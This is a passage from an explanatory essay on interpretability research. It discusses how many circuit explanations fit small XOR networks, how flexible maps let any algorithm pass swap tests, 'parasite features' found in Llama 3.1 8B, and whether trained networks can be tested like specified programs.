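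The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate results. It used the same swap test that the hand-built network passed, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

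These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, and many procedures agree on all four. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A stricter standard would also rule out some explanations. In the network above, either half gives the right answer by itself, but its output is 1/2 where the whole network's is 1, so an explanation of the exact output would have to include both halves. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving toward stricter standards, though they doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

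They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly holds that a system can have many correct descriptions without any of them being a mere interpretation, as a heart is both a pump and an organ that releases hormones. But those descriptions concern different things the heart does, while the two XOR programs are rival accounts of the same thing. A tester using one program may be satisfied with tests that a tester using the other would reject.

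### Maps that make any algorithm fit

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a map between the network's values and the algorithm's variables. Long before anyone applied such maps to trained networks, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any map is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a wall passes through a series of physical states, which we can label afterwards as the successive states of a word processor. The usual reply is that the map must also preserve causal relations, including what would have happened if some state had been different, and the swap test enforces this requirement.

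It is not enough if the map can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
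- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves its own activations, those activations identify the input and therefore determine the value of every intermediate result in any algorithm for the task. A sufficiently flexible map can give each of these values its own coordinate. When someone swaps one coordinate, the map can translate the new combination into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map does the computing and the network only reads out the result.

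The experiments went further than the theorem, because the match appeared even in networks that could not do the task. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test works out whether the first or the second person is the giver, then names the other. Language models with random weights can't do this, but a flexible map matched them to the algorithm perfectly. When Sutter and colleagues restricted the map to rotations, only the trained model came close to a perfect match, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability.

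Researchers have two good replies. They can require a map to work on inputs that weren't used to fit it, a test the flexible maps failed when the sentences used new names. Or they can allow only simple maps, as most already do.

Simple maps can also make a network appear to follow a rule it doesn't follow. Suppose a language model has one direction, s, that makes the next verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. It also has a neuron, g, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but affects nothing because it has no outgoing weights. We can describe the model with the coordinates p = g and q = s − g. For "The man", g and s are both −1, so p = −1 and q = 0. If we swap in p = +1 from a sentence about a woman and convert back, then g = 1 and s = q + p = 1. The verb becomes plural, so the model appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs.

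Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to introduce what they found in real models. They use the term "parasite feature" for such a combination of a direction that distinguishes inputs and an unrelated direction that changes the output. With maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they made a language model appear to follow the absurd rule about women and verbs.

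Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 27 and 64 by hand involves carrying a one. If the model adds the same way, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. The right map produced this effect. But when they removed the two directions that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten. The removal is not conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part, but accuracy should have fallen further if the model really carried the one through those directions.

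A proposed step is worth testing in two ways. If it is part of the network's own algorithm, swapping it should change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts, and removing it should make the network perform worse.

Some descriptions give a tester nothing definite to count, even if every map is legitimate. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching puzzle that stores the result for the first pair and the final answer, but never the result for the second pair. We can calculate the missing result from the two stored ones, so in that sense the circuit runs the step-by-step algorithm. But we may have to rewire the circuit to change a single result of that algorithm.

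### Networks with no short program

Some trained networks almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the labels they learned. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 images, each with a random label from ten classes. Writing out the labels takes about 3,322 bits. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of labels but only about 10⁹⁰³ programs of fewer than 3,000 bits, so the chance that any such program reproduces the list is less than one in 10⁹⁶.

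Real tasks have regularities, so this is an extreme case. But much of what a language model learns is also arbitrary, such as the dates of battles and the spelling of surnames. Ordinary programs use arbitrary facts too, but these are usually in a database separate from the code, and testers measure coverage only on the code. A network holds its facts and its equivalent of code in the same weights, so a tester cannot leave the facts out when measuring coverage.

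A network may also lack a short program because its computation is spread across too many neurons. If thousands of neurons each shift a score slightly, as Göring and colleagues suggest, a full description needs thousands of small terms. We can drop the smallest and still get most answers right. That would be good enough for many purposes, since engineers rarely know every detail of a large program either. It is less suitable for testing, because the answers that change are the close decisions, where mistakes are more likely.

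### A program without a specification

Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, asks what people do with programs instead of what programs are. The approach comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who thought a concept means nothing more than the operations that go with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts until someone shows that the two agree where both apply.

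Petricek considers how people run, create, understand and verify programs and networks. Only running is much the same for both, since a computer executes each as a long series of instructions. People write a program's logic, whereas training adjusts a network's numbers. People can understand a program by reading its code or asking whoever wrote it. They can verify it by proving that it meets its specification, but it is hard to prove anything about what a network really does.

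Compiled code resembles a trained network in that nobody chose its individual instructions. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, whereas training has no source code and only has to reduce a loss. Researchers such as Geng and colleagues have since proved facts about digit recognisers, but they took the conditions for those proofs from the networks' own activation patterns.

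The training objective is a kind of specification, but it doesn't define the correct output for most inputs. Aytekin's small squaring network returns about 32 when given 10. The objective covered only inputs between −2.5 and 2.5, so this output doesn't violate it. We can call 32 a mistake only because we know that the network was supposed to compute squares.

Geiger and colleagues raise a similar problem from a philosophical angle. Suppose a network solves the matching puzzle except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Strictly speaking, the network perfectly implements an algorithm with an exception for that pair, not the simple algorithm. To say that it gets the pair wrong, we have to prefer the simple algorithm even though it fits the network less well. They suggest possible reasons for this preference, including two that depend on more than the network itself: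 simpler algorithms may predict better, and a larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it.

A defender of the analogy can reply that people find bugs in plenty of ordinary software that has no written specification. Some networks also perform tasks that are clearly specified, such as addition on a clock face, and companies that build chatbots publish documents about how the chatbots should behave.

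A document that calls for polite and truthful answers specifies a network's outputs, and a tester can use it to judge them. Coverage in aviation relies on more detailed requirements. When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, engineers can look for the requirement it serves. If they find one, they are missing a test, and if they find none, the line may not belong in the program. When tests leave a neuron off, the document about answers does not help a tester decide whether a test is missing or the neuron may be unnecessary.
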